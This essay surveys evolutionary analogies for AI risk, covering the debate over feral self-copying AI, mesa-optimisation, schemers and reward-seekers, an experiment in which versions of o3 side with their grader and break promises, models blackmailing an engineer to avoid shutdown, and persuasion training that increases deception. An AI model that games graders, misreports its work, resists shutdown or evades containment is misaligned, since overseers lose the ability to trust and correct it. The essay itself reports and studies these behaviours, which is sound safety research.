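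Rainey and Hochberg say that the AI they describe does not replicate, in a passage that Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. This is a problem because Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that people and AI would form a new individual only if the combination itself reproduced and passed on its traits. An AI that persists without reproducing can change which people have children, but it doesn't create lineages of human–AI pairs.

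Rainey's clearest candidate is a society in which every child receives an AI derived from those of its parents. These human-AI pairs would vary and have descendants that resembled them, so selection could act on the pair. Another candidate is a company. Companies compete but don't ordinarily reproduce, but if an AI held a company's routines and accumulated knowledge, someone could copy it into a new firm and hire new staff to work with it. Markets might then favour the combinations that spread best, and people would keep their jobs insofar as they followed the AI's routines. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, because selection on the combined unit does not depend on which part came first. He sets out conditions for recognising a transition, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*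 (2026) stresses that he does not predict one.

The child's inherited AI would take human generations to evolve, so it is a more remote concern than the one in *Evolvable AI*. The company could spread much faster, and the remedy that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend would not cover it, because people would do all the copying.

### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise several objections to the claim that domestication keeps AI safe. The first is that it assumes central control. Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so anyone can copy and alter the models cheaply. The three writers think the result looks more like ecology than husbandry, because users, hobbyists and competitors all choose among the variants.

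Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages, often without a plan. He adds that people with different tastes pull AI in different directions, which makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish.

The two sides are looking at different things. Boudry asks who sets the standard, and his opponents ask who can stop the copying.

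| | People can stop the copying | Nobody can stop the copying |
|---|---|---|
| People set the standard | A developer testing its own models | Strangers altering a published model |
| No one sets the standard | Tierra, confined to its computer | A self-copying program loose on the internet |

Boudry is right that strangers altering a published model are not engaged in blind selection. But a developer can't recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded, the way a dog breeder can keep a dangerous dog from breeding. Variety among the people altering models also helps less than he suggests. It makes all AI unlikely to go wrong in the same way, but one bad variant may be enough to start a feral population. If 10,000 people each had a one in 10,000 chance of releasing a self-copying agent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

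### Selection after release

A company may select for docility, but others may then select versions of its model for different traits. Social media platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, and criminals may favour those good at attacking computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that this later selection can bring back selfish traits that the developer had bred out.

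Boudry accepts that this may do a lot of harm, but attributes it to the people who wanted those traits, as he did with cigarettes. His opponents had asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to contain more of its main drug. Boudry gives the same answer as he did for the spaniels' ears, that the breeders' wishes already explain the result.

His explanation is the better one, and it matters for choosing a remedy because, unlike a blind process, a platform's owners can be fined. But it doesn't make the harm smaller or address the worry that an agent selected to evade filters would be better equipped to go feral if it escaped.

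### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers breed animals for milk or wool, and neither affects whether the farmer can control the herd. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI is different because people select it for intelligence, the trait that has allowed humans to control other species. Boudry replies that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to escape, again citing chess programs.

According to the Price equation, selection changes controllability only if controllability covaries with whatever people are selecting for. Suppose that in each round developers keep models that average one standard deviation above the mean in capability, and that the next round inherits their traits in full. If capability and controllability are unrelated, controllability will stay the same. If the correlation between them is −0.3, controllability will fall by 0.3 standard deviations a round, though nobody wanted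 it to. If the correlation is positive, controllability will rise.

Selection can change a trait that nobody is selecting for. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents by the word fragment, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds, because the agents that wrote out their working got more sums right but were also charged more. This does not show that intelligence and controllability are linked in the same way.

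Boudry's evidence that they aren't comes from the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies towards better-behaved models and that newer models score higher on alignment tests, which measure whether an AI does what people intend. If so, developers have been selecting for good behaviour along with capability, and this selection could outweigh a negative link between the two. However, higher scores are evidence of better behaviour only to the extent that the tests are accurate.

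### Tests that see only behaviour

The July reply takes up that last point. Müller and colleagues argue that as AI becomes more complex, people will be able to evaluate only its phenotype, the biological term for an organism's observable traits, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but repeats that breeders long worked this way.

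Breeders could do so safely because no dog can do much damage before its owner finds out. To be 95% confident that a model fails catastrophically less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure, all of them typical of real use. A model that failed once in a million uses would still fail about 100 times a day if it were used 100 million times a day. That rate is tolerable for ordinary faults, which developers would soon find and correct, but not if a single failure could release a program that copies itself.

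### Why containment selects for escape

If AI escaped, attempts to get rid of it would select for resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any imperfect control over evolving AI will favour whatever can get round it.

Suppose 10,000 copies of a program are loose on the internet, and ten of them happen to be good at hiding. Both groups triple in number before each sweep by defenders, which deletes 90% of the ordinary copies but only 40% of the evasive ones.

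| Sweeps completed | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2,997 | 18 | 3,015 |
| 4 | 81 | 105 | 186 |
| 8 | 1 | 1,102 | 1,103 |
| 12 | 0 | 11,568 | 11,568 |

By the twelfth sweep there are more copies than at the start, and nearly all are evasive, although the defenders seem to be winning for the first four sweeps.

But imperfect control can still succeed. If each sweep deleted more than two-thirds of the evasive copies, they would dwindle too, even though selection still favoured them over the ordinary ones. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everybody. Defenders need a measure strong enough to reduce the numbers of every variant, including those that haven't appeared yet.

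Defenders can adapt too, so the outcome depends on which side adapts faster. In Boudry's comparison with computer viruses, hackers have written viruses that alter their own code to escape detection, but defenders have updated their software long before every computer was infected. In the example above, if defenders learned after the fourth sweep to delete 80% of the evasive copies, the number of those copies would fall by 40% from one sweep to the next.

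Computer viruses are the closest precedent, and decades without a catastrophe are somewhat reassuring. But this record is mostly evidence about people, because hackers design the new viruses and other people design the defences, at about the same speed. A program that could design its own improvements might adapt faster than any hacker, though defenders would also have AI to help them.

### The exchange over precaution

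Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary for PNAS, arguing that *Evolvable AI* overstated how close the danger was. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026 by invoking the precautionary principle, as worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They wrote that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They found it alarming that they and Hendrycks had arrived at the same intuition.

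Boudry thinks the precautionary principle is biased against new technology because it counts the harm the technology might do and ignores the harm of going without it. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that a narrower rule might apply to catastrophic and irreversible risks. But he doubts that machine learning experts are the right people to judge whether AI will have goals of its own, which he considers partly a matter for biologists and psychologists.

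The Rio wording is more modest than the rule that Müller and colleagues derive from it, because it covers only cost-effective measures. Their rule, to prepare for the worst case that any expert believes in, could justify almost any expense. In Boudry's examples, however, people knew a good deal about both risks and could see that they had chosen the larger one, and nobody has comparable figures for AI that evolves.

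Boudry also disagreed with Müller and colleagues about a comparison with COVID-19. *Evolvable AI* had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry took this as a claim about how dangerous viruses evolve. Müller and colleagues said they had meant that before the pandemic people already knew the routes by which such diseases emerge, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone had identified all the routes, and expects that predicting which feral AIs will cause trouble will be just as hard.

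The practical disagreement is narrower than this suggests. Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich all think that blind evolution of AI in the open would be dangerous, and *Evolvable AI* takes the same view. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would barely affect honest users. The argument over precaution matters more for measures that would restrict them heavily. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control over the reproduction of AI to be "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would rule out publishing a model's parameters, which many people now use.

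### Whether a system can become a lineage

A ban on evolvable AI requires some way of recognising it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published eight days after the reply, argue that regulators can't yet apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems because nobody has made it measurable. Besides asking how capable a model is, they want assessors to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" The assessors would look for five properties in the whole system, including its memory and tools:

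1. Replication: it can create new copies or instances of itself on its own.
2. Heredity: prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one version to the next.
3. Variation: something changes those features, such as retraining, merging models or self-modification.
4. Selection: rewards, sales, user engagement or success at evading controls determine which versions last.
5. Access: it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's procedures.

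The first four amount to Lewontin's conditions, with replication spelled out. The fifth separates Tierra from a program on the open internet.

A hypothetical office assistant rewrites its own instructions every night, keeps the changes its users rate highly and can browse the web. It has every property needed to evolve on its own except replication, since only the vendor can start a new copy. If the vendor lets it open cloud accounts to handle busy periods, it may gain the ability to replicate too. A test of capability alone would not detect this change, because the assistant's model is no more capable than before.

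Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools and merged models. They also want firm conditions for release. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke. Before release, testers would check that the agent still accepted being shut down in unfamiliar conditions.

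They don't specify in their letter how much of each property is too much, so most of the thresholds they ask for still have to be set. The records would also depend on the developer's cooperation. If someone downloads a published model, removes the signature and alters the rest, there is no pedigree, and the original developer has nothing to revoke.

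## Whether training resembles evolution closely enough to predict an AI's goals

An AI doesn't have to become a lineage, or even have rivals, to end up with goals that its makers never chose. Training alone might produce them. The usual argument for this rests on human evolution:

1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for one thing, passing on their genes.
2. The people it produced want other things, such as tasty food, sex and friends, and pursue them even when that leaves fewer descendants.
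3. Training an AI on a reward resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this mismatch.
4. Training may therefore produce an AI that wants something other than what its developers rewarded.

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program, gives a model's output a score called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. An argument based on this process, unlike Hendrycks's, doesn't depend on competition, so it would apply equally if one company had a monopoly on AI.

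### From genes to sucralose

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced terms for discussing this question. Training searches for a model that scores well, and the model it finds may itself search for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger and colleagues called such a model a mesa-optimiser. Inner alignment is the problem of making the model's goal match the standard that training applied, and outer alignment is the problem of making that standard match what the developers want.

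For humans, natural selection is the outer search and the brain does the inner one. A plant only carries out responses selection built into it, so it has no goal that could be wrong. People make plans and can do things no ancestor did, including deciding not to have children.

Hubinger and his co-authors also explained why selection didn't simply produce people who want descendants. To see anything wrong with stubbing its toe, a baby that cared only about its genes would have to work out that an injury might one day reduce its chances of finding a mate. A baby that dislikes pain doesn't need this reasoning. Pain is a proxy for lower fitness because the two usually go together, and proxies are quicker to compute and easier to build in than fitness itself.

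In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added a claim about timing, which he called the "sharp left turn". Skills learned in one area often work in others, because the same logic and physics apply everywhere, but Soares saw nothing comparable that would align an AI's goals. Its abilities might therefore improve suddenly while its good behaviour, learned in familiar situations, failed to keep up. He drew a comparison with human evolution. Apes that ate because they were hungry behaved much as if they wanted descendants, but when their descendants became able to reason about genes, they invented condoms and still didn't eat for the sake of their genes.

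Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, put more weight on unpredictability in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, but people later invented sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost none. Someone who knew exactly what selection had favoured might have predicted that people would like energy-rich food, but probably not that they would buy sweeteners without energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to be related to its training just as indirectly. Odd goals aren't necessarily dangerous, so the book needs further arguments to show that they would lead to human extinction.

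### Mutations and gradients

How far the comparison holds depends on how the two processes work. Natural selection works on mutations, which arise whether or not they would help. Training instead computes a gradient, which is a list showing how much the score would change if each of the model's parameters rose slightly. It then adjusts all the parameters at once in the direction that improves the score. (Programmers usually speak of gradient descent, because they treat the score as an error to reduce.)

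Engineers also use methods that fall between the two. Suppose a model has a single parameter x, currently 1, and its score is −(x − 3)², which is highest when x is 3. Calculus gives the slope at 1 as 4. An evolution strategy gets there without calculus, by testing variants. A variant with x at 0.9 scores −4.41 and one at 1.1 scores −3.61. The difference is 0.80 over a distance of 0.2, which is again a slope of 4. With many parameters, the estimate is

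gradient ≈ average of F(θ + σε) × ε/σ

Here θ stands for the current parameters, ε for random noise, σ for the size of the noise and F for the score. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari games with this method. It uses random variation, as evolution does, but combines the results of all the variants into one adjustment instead of copying the highest-scoring ones.

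Natural selection can also resemble gradient descent. In the Price equation, selection changes a population's average trait by Cov(w, z)/w̄, where w is fitness, z is the trait and w̄ is average fitness. If the trait follows a bell curve with variance σ², the covariance equals σ² times the average slope of fitness against the trait. Selection therefore moves the average trait in the direction that increases fitness, and moves it faster when the slope is steeper or the population more varied. The biologist Russell Lande derived results of this kind in the 1970s.

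Natural selection, like training, can be described as learning. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, treat selection as a way for a population to gain information about its environment. Until it has that information, a lineage does worse than one that was suited to the environment from the start. They call this shortfall "regret" and show that it limits how much information selection can have gained. They also prove that, in the long run, selection is an optimal method for the basic problem that evolving populations face. So we can't assume that evolution learns too badly to tell us anything about good learners.

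Reinforcement learning of language models also resembles selection among behaviours. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives "replicator-like dynamics" for it, named after the equation biologists use to describe how types that do better than average spread. Suppose a model uses brute computation on 60% of its problems, with a 90% success rate, and a specialised method on the other 40%, with a 60% success rate. Its average success rate is 78%. In the simplest replicator model, the specialised method's share falls in one step to 40% × 60/78, or about 31%, even though it usually gives the right answer. The paper calls such losses "expression pruning". Godfrey-Smith's distinction still holds, because behaviours inside a model don't reproduce, but one behaviour can still displace another.

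### What a genome can specify

The larger differences are in what each process can adjust and who directs it. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can hold less than 800 megabytes of information, too little to set each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections individually. Instead, the genome specifies a learner with senses, learning rules and innate rewards such as sweetness, and experience shapes most of the rest. Selection could affect what adults want only by altering this learner. Training sets a model's parameters directly, so developers can reward a particular kind of answer and change the parameters that produce it.

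Training also differs from human evolution because developers supervise it. They can read a model's written reasoning, put the model in artificial situations, change the reward and train it again. During human evolution, nobody was there to notice the first signs of a taste for sweetness and start over.

These are real advantages, but a gradient depends only on the score. If two sets of parameters give the same answers in training for different reasons, they get the same score, and developers would have to tell them apart by other means.

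### Pope, Byrnes and Cannell

The AI researcher Quintin Pope denies that training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he attributes humanity's leap in progress to culture. People learned a great deal during their lives, but almost none of it entered their genes, so most of it was lost when they died. Progress sped up enormously once culture became good enough at preserving what they learned. Pope argues that AI training has no similar gain to make, because it already stores what a model learns in its parameters.

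Pope has also objected that modern people aren't ancestral people moved to a new environment. Each person learns from birth, so each life is a new training run. A child who eats ice cream gets a burst of reward from the brain and learns to want more. On this account, the ice cream example shows only that a learner comes to want what it is rewarded for, so developers should avoid rewarding what they don't want.

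This is a good reply to anyone who treats the human leap as a forecast for AI, but it doesn't rule out a leap by another route. Pope allowed for two such routes, through AIs that do AI research and AIs that seek out their own training data. The ice cream reply also has a gap. People made ice cream themselves because they already liked sugar and fat. An AI that kept learning while it acted in the world could also create its own rewards, and its developers would not have chosen that part of its training.

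Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, denies the same premise for a different reason. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argues that people match up the wrong things when they draw the analogy.

| In humans | In AI, on the usual analogy | In AI, on Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers designing learning methods |
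| Genome | Trained parameters | Code, including the reward function |
| Learning during life | Learning after training | Training |
| An adult's desires | The model's goals | The model's goals |

Byrnes argues that what people want should be compared with their brains' innate rewards, not their genetic fitness. The match is closer but still imperfect. Someone may refuse to try a drug because they know it would feel wonderful. A learner can therefore know what would bring it reward without wanting it. Byrnes still sees a worrying human precedent for AI. In a 2025 review of the debate, he expressed concern about systems that go on learning by themselves, as human societies have.

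Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison but denies that evolution's outcome was bad. In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), he points out that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's standard, with about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Contraception has so far done little to reduce that success if it is measured by how many copies of their genes people have made.

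But a large population doesn't show that people care about their genes. Few men donate sperm, though it is an easy way to have many descendants. Proxies such as lust worked well until contraception let people have sex without having children. Cannell does have a point about degree, since an AI that served its makers as well as people have served their genes would have done very well so far. The worry is that an AI would begin to depart from its makers' goals once it had the means, as people did with their genes.

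Human evolution is also a single case. It shows that a powerful search can produce a mind with aims that differ from what the search selected for, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens or which aims to expect.

### Any motive that earns reward

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a way to reason about an AI's motives without relying on the human case. Their "behavioural selection model" treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what it does. Training strengthens the patterns behind highly rewarded actions. To predict whether a motive will gain influence, one asks what it would lead the AI to do and whether training would strengthen the motive as a result.

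If a coding agent's reward depends on how many tests its code passes and on a score from another model, several quite different motives could lead it to earn the highest reward.

| Motive | Why training would strengthen it | What the AI might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Getting reward | It aims at the score itself | Whatever it thinks a grader would like |
| A long-term goal, such as making paperclips | The AI needs to be in use to pursue its goal, so it performs well | Try to gain power |
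| A patchwork of narrow habits | Each habit pays in its own kind of task | Depends on the habits |

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "schemers" for AIs with the long-term kind of motive. Reward-seekers belong to a wider class, "fitness-seekers", which want to be selected or want something that leads directly to selection. The patchwork can be uneven. For example, Anthropic researchers found a model that exploited flawed tests when writing code but behaved well in conversation.

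The table omits the motive developers want a model to have, which is to do what they intend. A model with this motive earns full marks only if the reward is flawless. If one of the tests contains a mistake, a model that writes correct code fails it, while one that returns the expected wrong answer passes. Each time this happens, training slightly favours the motive of the model that passed.

Selection alone isn't enough to predict which of the well-rewarded motives a model will end up with. Mallen and Shlegeris also consider priors, their term for everything else that makes a motive likely. One prior favours schemers, because thousands of long-term goals would lead to scheming but there is only one reward to seek. However, schemers have to work out each time why performing well serves their goal, and training may favour quicker reasoning. Models also learn first from human writing, which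 may make obedience or honesty easy to adopt.

A model also can't be rewarded for something it never tries. Many current models probably finish training without ever attempting some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. Mutations are random, but what a model tries depends on what it is already inclined to do. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* therefore argues that developers should pay attention to which motives get tried, and not only to the reward. Using a toy model, the research group Geodesic examined how an AI's starting dispositions affect the outcome of reinforcement learning, and described a tendency for dispositions that start out stronger to gain more strength.

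Developers then select further by testing the trained model. They might sincerely offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and give itself away, but a schemer that wanted to stay in use would refuse, just as a loyal model would. Such tests could therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave the schemers, which are more dangerous. Schemers may also give themselves away, however, if they mistake a test for a real opportunity to pursue their own goals.

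Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if pure reward-seekers are plausible, so are their close relatives, and that their risks differ. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models increasingly fit this description: they write expected answers directly into their code, train on the questions of a test they are about to take, and play down problems in their work. But the pattern is still somewhat incoherent, and cheating by itself doesn't reveal a motive, because a model may have learned one trick without any concept of a grader.

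### What o3 did for its grader

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves exactly like one whose goal is to help its users, as long as the grader rewards helping them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these goals apart by changing the model's beliefs about its grader.

They generated thousands of documents, such as fake news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader liked a certain style of code and that users disliked it. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy then used the style more often than the second, the model was siding with its grader. The size of the difference measured how strongly:

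gap = (rate when the grader likes the style and users don't) − (rate when users like it and the grader doesn't)

The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because in early trials, models that learned one party's preference assumed that the others shared it.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They used three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whichever authority opposed it, though the increase was small and uncertain on two of the four main tests.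 Little changed in pairs that didn't involve the grader, so the models had not just become more suggestible.

In another experiment, on honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
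|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 9% is the striking figure. When it thought that honesty would be rewarded, it was more honest than the early version. Training had made o3's honesty depend on the grader rather than making it dishonest across the board. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

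This only partly fits the story about human evolution. People mostly ignore fitness, the standard by which selection shaped them, and for nearly all of history they had never heard of genes. The baby with the stubbed toe couldn't have aimed at fitness, whereas a language model has read about graders and can aim to satisfy them. By the end of training, o3's behaviour followed the reward closely, and the mismatch was between the reward and what its developers wanted. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, that looks more like a failure of outer alignment than of inner alignment. It could still be an inner alignment failure, because the experiment doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal.

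To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority, and the method mostly identified the right authority. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where both learned to cheat by altering the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for one model, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

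The evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, o3, mostly on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the rise with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents didn't work well, since their own had taken many attempts to get right. Given this uncertainty, it is also too early to treat o3 as typical.

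### Why variety in training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces "trait selection decomposition", a mathematical framework that separates and measures the pressures behind such a change, much as the Price equation separates selection from transmission. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework against real training runs. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

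Suppose training consists of 100 updates, and each one makes whatever earned the reward 10% stronger. A habit suited to one kind of task starts with a strength of 0.01 and grows only when that kind of task comes up. Reward-seeking starts 10,000 times weaker but grows at every update.

| Kinds of task | Updates for each kind | Final strength of each habit | Final strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
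| 1 | 100 | 138 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

Reward-seeking never catches up when there is only one kind of task, but with 100 kinds it ends up ahead of every habit. *Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in a more careful toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start, and the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

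This is awkward for developers, because variety in training is also the standard way to correct narrow habits. If a model has learned to run to the right when it should be collecting a coin, developers can correct it by putting coins in other places. That won't stop a model from seeking reward, since it will go wherever the reward is. The prediction might also explain the result with Olmo, if Olmo's training was less varied than o3's, but that is a guess.

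The same reasoning would apply to any general strategy that earned reward, including a sincere wish to do what the developers intend. Developers can encourage that wish before reinforcement learning begins, but it earns less reward wherever the grader is wrong. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that, if flawed rewards are going to strengthen some unwanted motive, developers could prepare a fairly harmless one for them to strengthen, as engineers build a spillway to take a reservoir's overflow.

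### Whether good behaviour carries over

Soares's claim that an AI's good behaviour will not carry over to new situations can also be tested directly. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on the original ones but not in separate audits. This is what one would expect if the models had learned only how to do well on those dilemmas.

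Other training carried over much better. When the models learned to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, their own misbehaviour on one test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from the task in the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. OpenAI similarly reports that using reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved models' behaviour on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains held up when people tried to undo them.

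Other evidence is less encouraging. In earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite, some of the same researchers found that alignment training carried over significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders during training.

Whether good behaviour spreads therefore seems to depend on how developers train for it. The successes count against the strong reading of the sharp left turn, on which nothing helps good behaviour spread to new situations, but they don't show that it will spread far enough. The tests covered situations that people could devise and score, and a model that had learned to recognise what graders like, as o3 apparently had, might do well on many of them for the wrong reason. Højmark's method could check for that if developers applied it before and after this kind of training.

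## What traits appear when people and markets do the selecting

Breeders can get exactly the trait they measure and still end up with animals they don't want. This has happened with laying hens, because breeders can easily count eggs while missing how the hens affect one another.

### Muir's hens

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. Farmers commonly limit the damage by trimming the birds' beaks, which is painful. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), the animal scientist William Muir describes an attempt to breed hens that didn't need trimming. Starting in 1982, he caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole, regardless of how well its best hen had done. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments.

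| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Unselected hens that lived alone died at 9.1% a year, so by the sixth generation sharing a cage no longer added to the risk of dying. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Eggs per hen rose 2.6-fold, mainly because the hens lived twice as long, while their daily rate of laying rose by less than a third.

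Muir's birds came from a commercial line. For the next 20 years, the line's owners kept selecting hens by what each produced when caged alone. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) compares the resulting hens with Muir's and with an unselected control line from the original stock. All the hens had untrimmed beaks.

| Line | What breeders selected | Egg production when housed alone | Deaths by 58 weeks, twelve to a cage |
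|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Individual output, housed alone | Highest | 89% |
| Muir's | Performance of the whole family in one cage | Middle | 20% |
| Control | Nothing | Lowest | 54% |

The commercial breeder got what it selected for, since its hens laid best when they lived alone. But a hen caged alone can't hurt other hens, so the breeder's records didn't show how she would treat neighbours.

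The geneticist Bruce Griffing had shown in the 1960s why this can go wrong. A gene's total effect on output in a cage of n birds is

T = D + (n − 1)S

where D is its effect on the output of the hen that carries it and S is its effect on each of her cage-mates. Suppose a gene makes a hen more aggressive, so that she lays 10 more eggs but each cage-mate lays 2 fewer. A breeder who tests hens alone sees a gain of 10 and keeps the gene. In a cage of twelve the total is 10 − 22, a loss of 12 eggs. A breeder who compares whole cages sees that loss and rejects the gene.

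Breeders can also get this benefit by selecting individual birds, if they house relatives together. Muir and colleagues describe an experiment in which breeders selected individual quail for weight, housing some with relatives and others with random companions. An aggressive quail's relatives are likely to be aggressive too, so when it lives with them, its own weight reflects some of the harm that aggression causes. Quail housed with relatives gained about ten times as much from selection as the others, and fewer died from fighting.

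The 89% death rate isn't typical of egg farms, which trim beaks and dim the lights. It also comes from one commercial line, so chance changes over 20 years may account for part of the gap. Even so, a breeder who selects on output alone can make animals worse in ways the output figures don't measure.

Companies may judge AI agents much as the commercial breeder judged hens, by what each produces for its owner. If an agent succeeds partly by misleading customers, their losses won't appear in the owner's figures. Muir's method worked because it counted the harm hens did to each other as well as the eggs they laid. Fines and compensation can similarly make customers' losses count in a company's figures.

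### Winning sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become more deceptive when people train them to win over an audience. The title alludes to Alexander's essay. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronic goods, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

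For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model then played 20 people with different biographies, who each said which message they preferred and why. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winners. In one version of the experiment, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misleading claims. These are the results with text feedback:

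| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

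Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one, Llama's pitch for a watch case began to include the phrase "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Campaign statements also became more populist, with more attacks on enemies such as "the radical progressive left".

El and Zou emphasise percentages that make the increases sound larger than they are. Qwen's misleading posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 per thousand to 48. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise is about three more misleading pitches per thousand, which is hard to distinguish from noise because the share of the untrained model's pitches that GPT-4o judged misleading varied from 1.76% to 2.54%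 when El and Zou repeated the check.

Deception can't explain most of the gain in sales either. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each extra misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, together they would add only 0.32 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. A company could therefore discard the misleading pitches and keep nearly all the advantage, if it had a reason to look for them. In Qwen's social media posts, where deception rose most, it could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points by the same calculation, so removing it might give up more of the gain.

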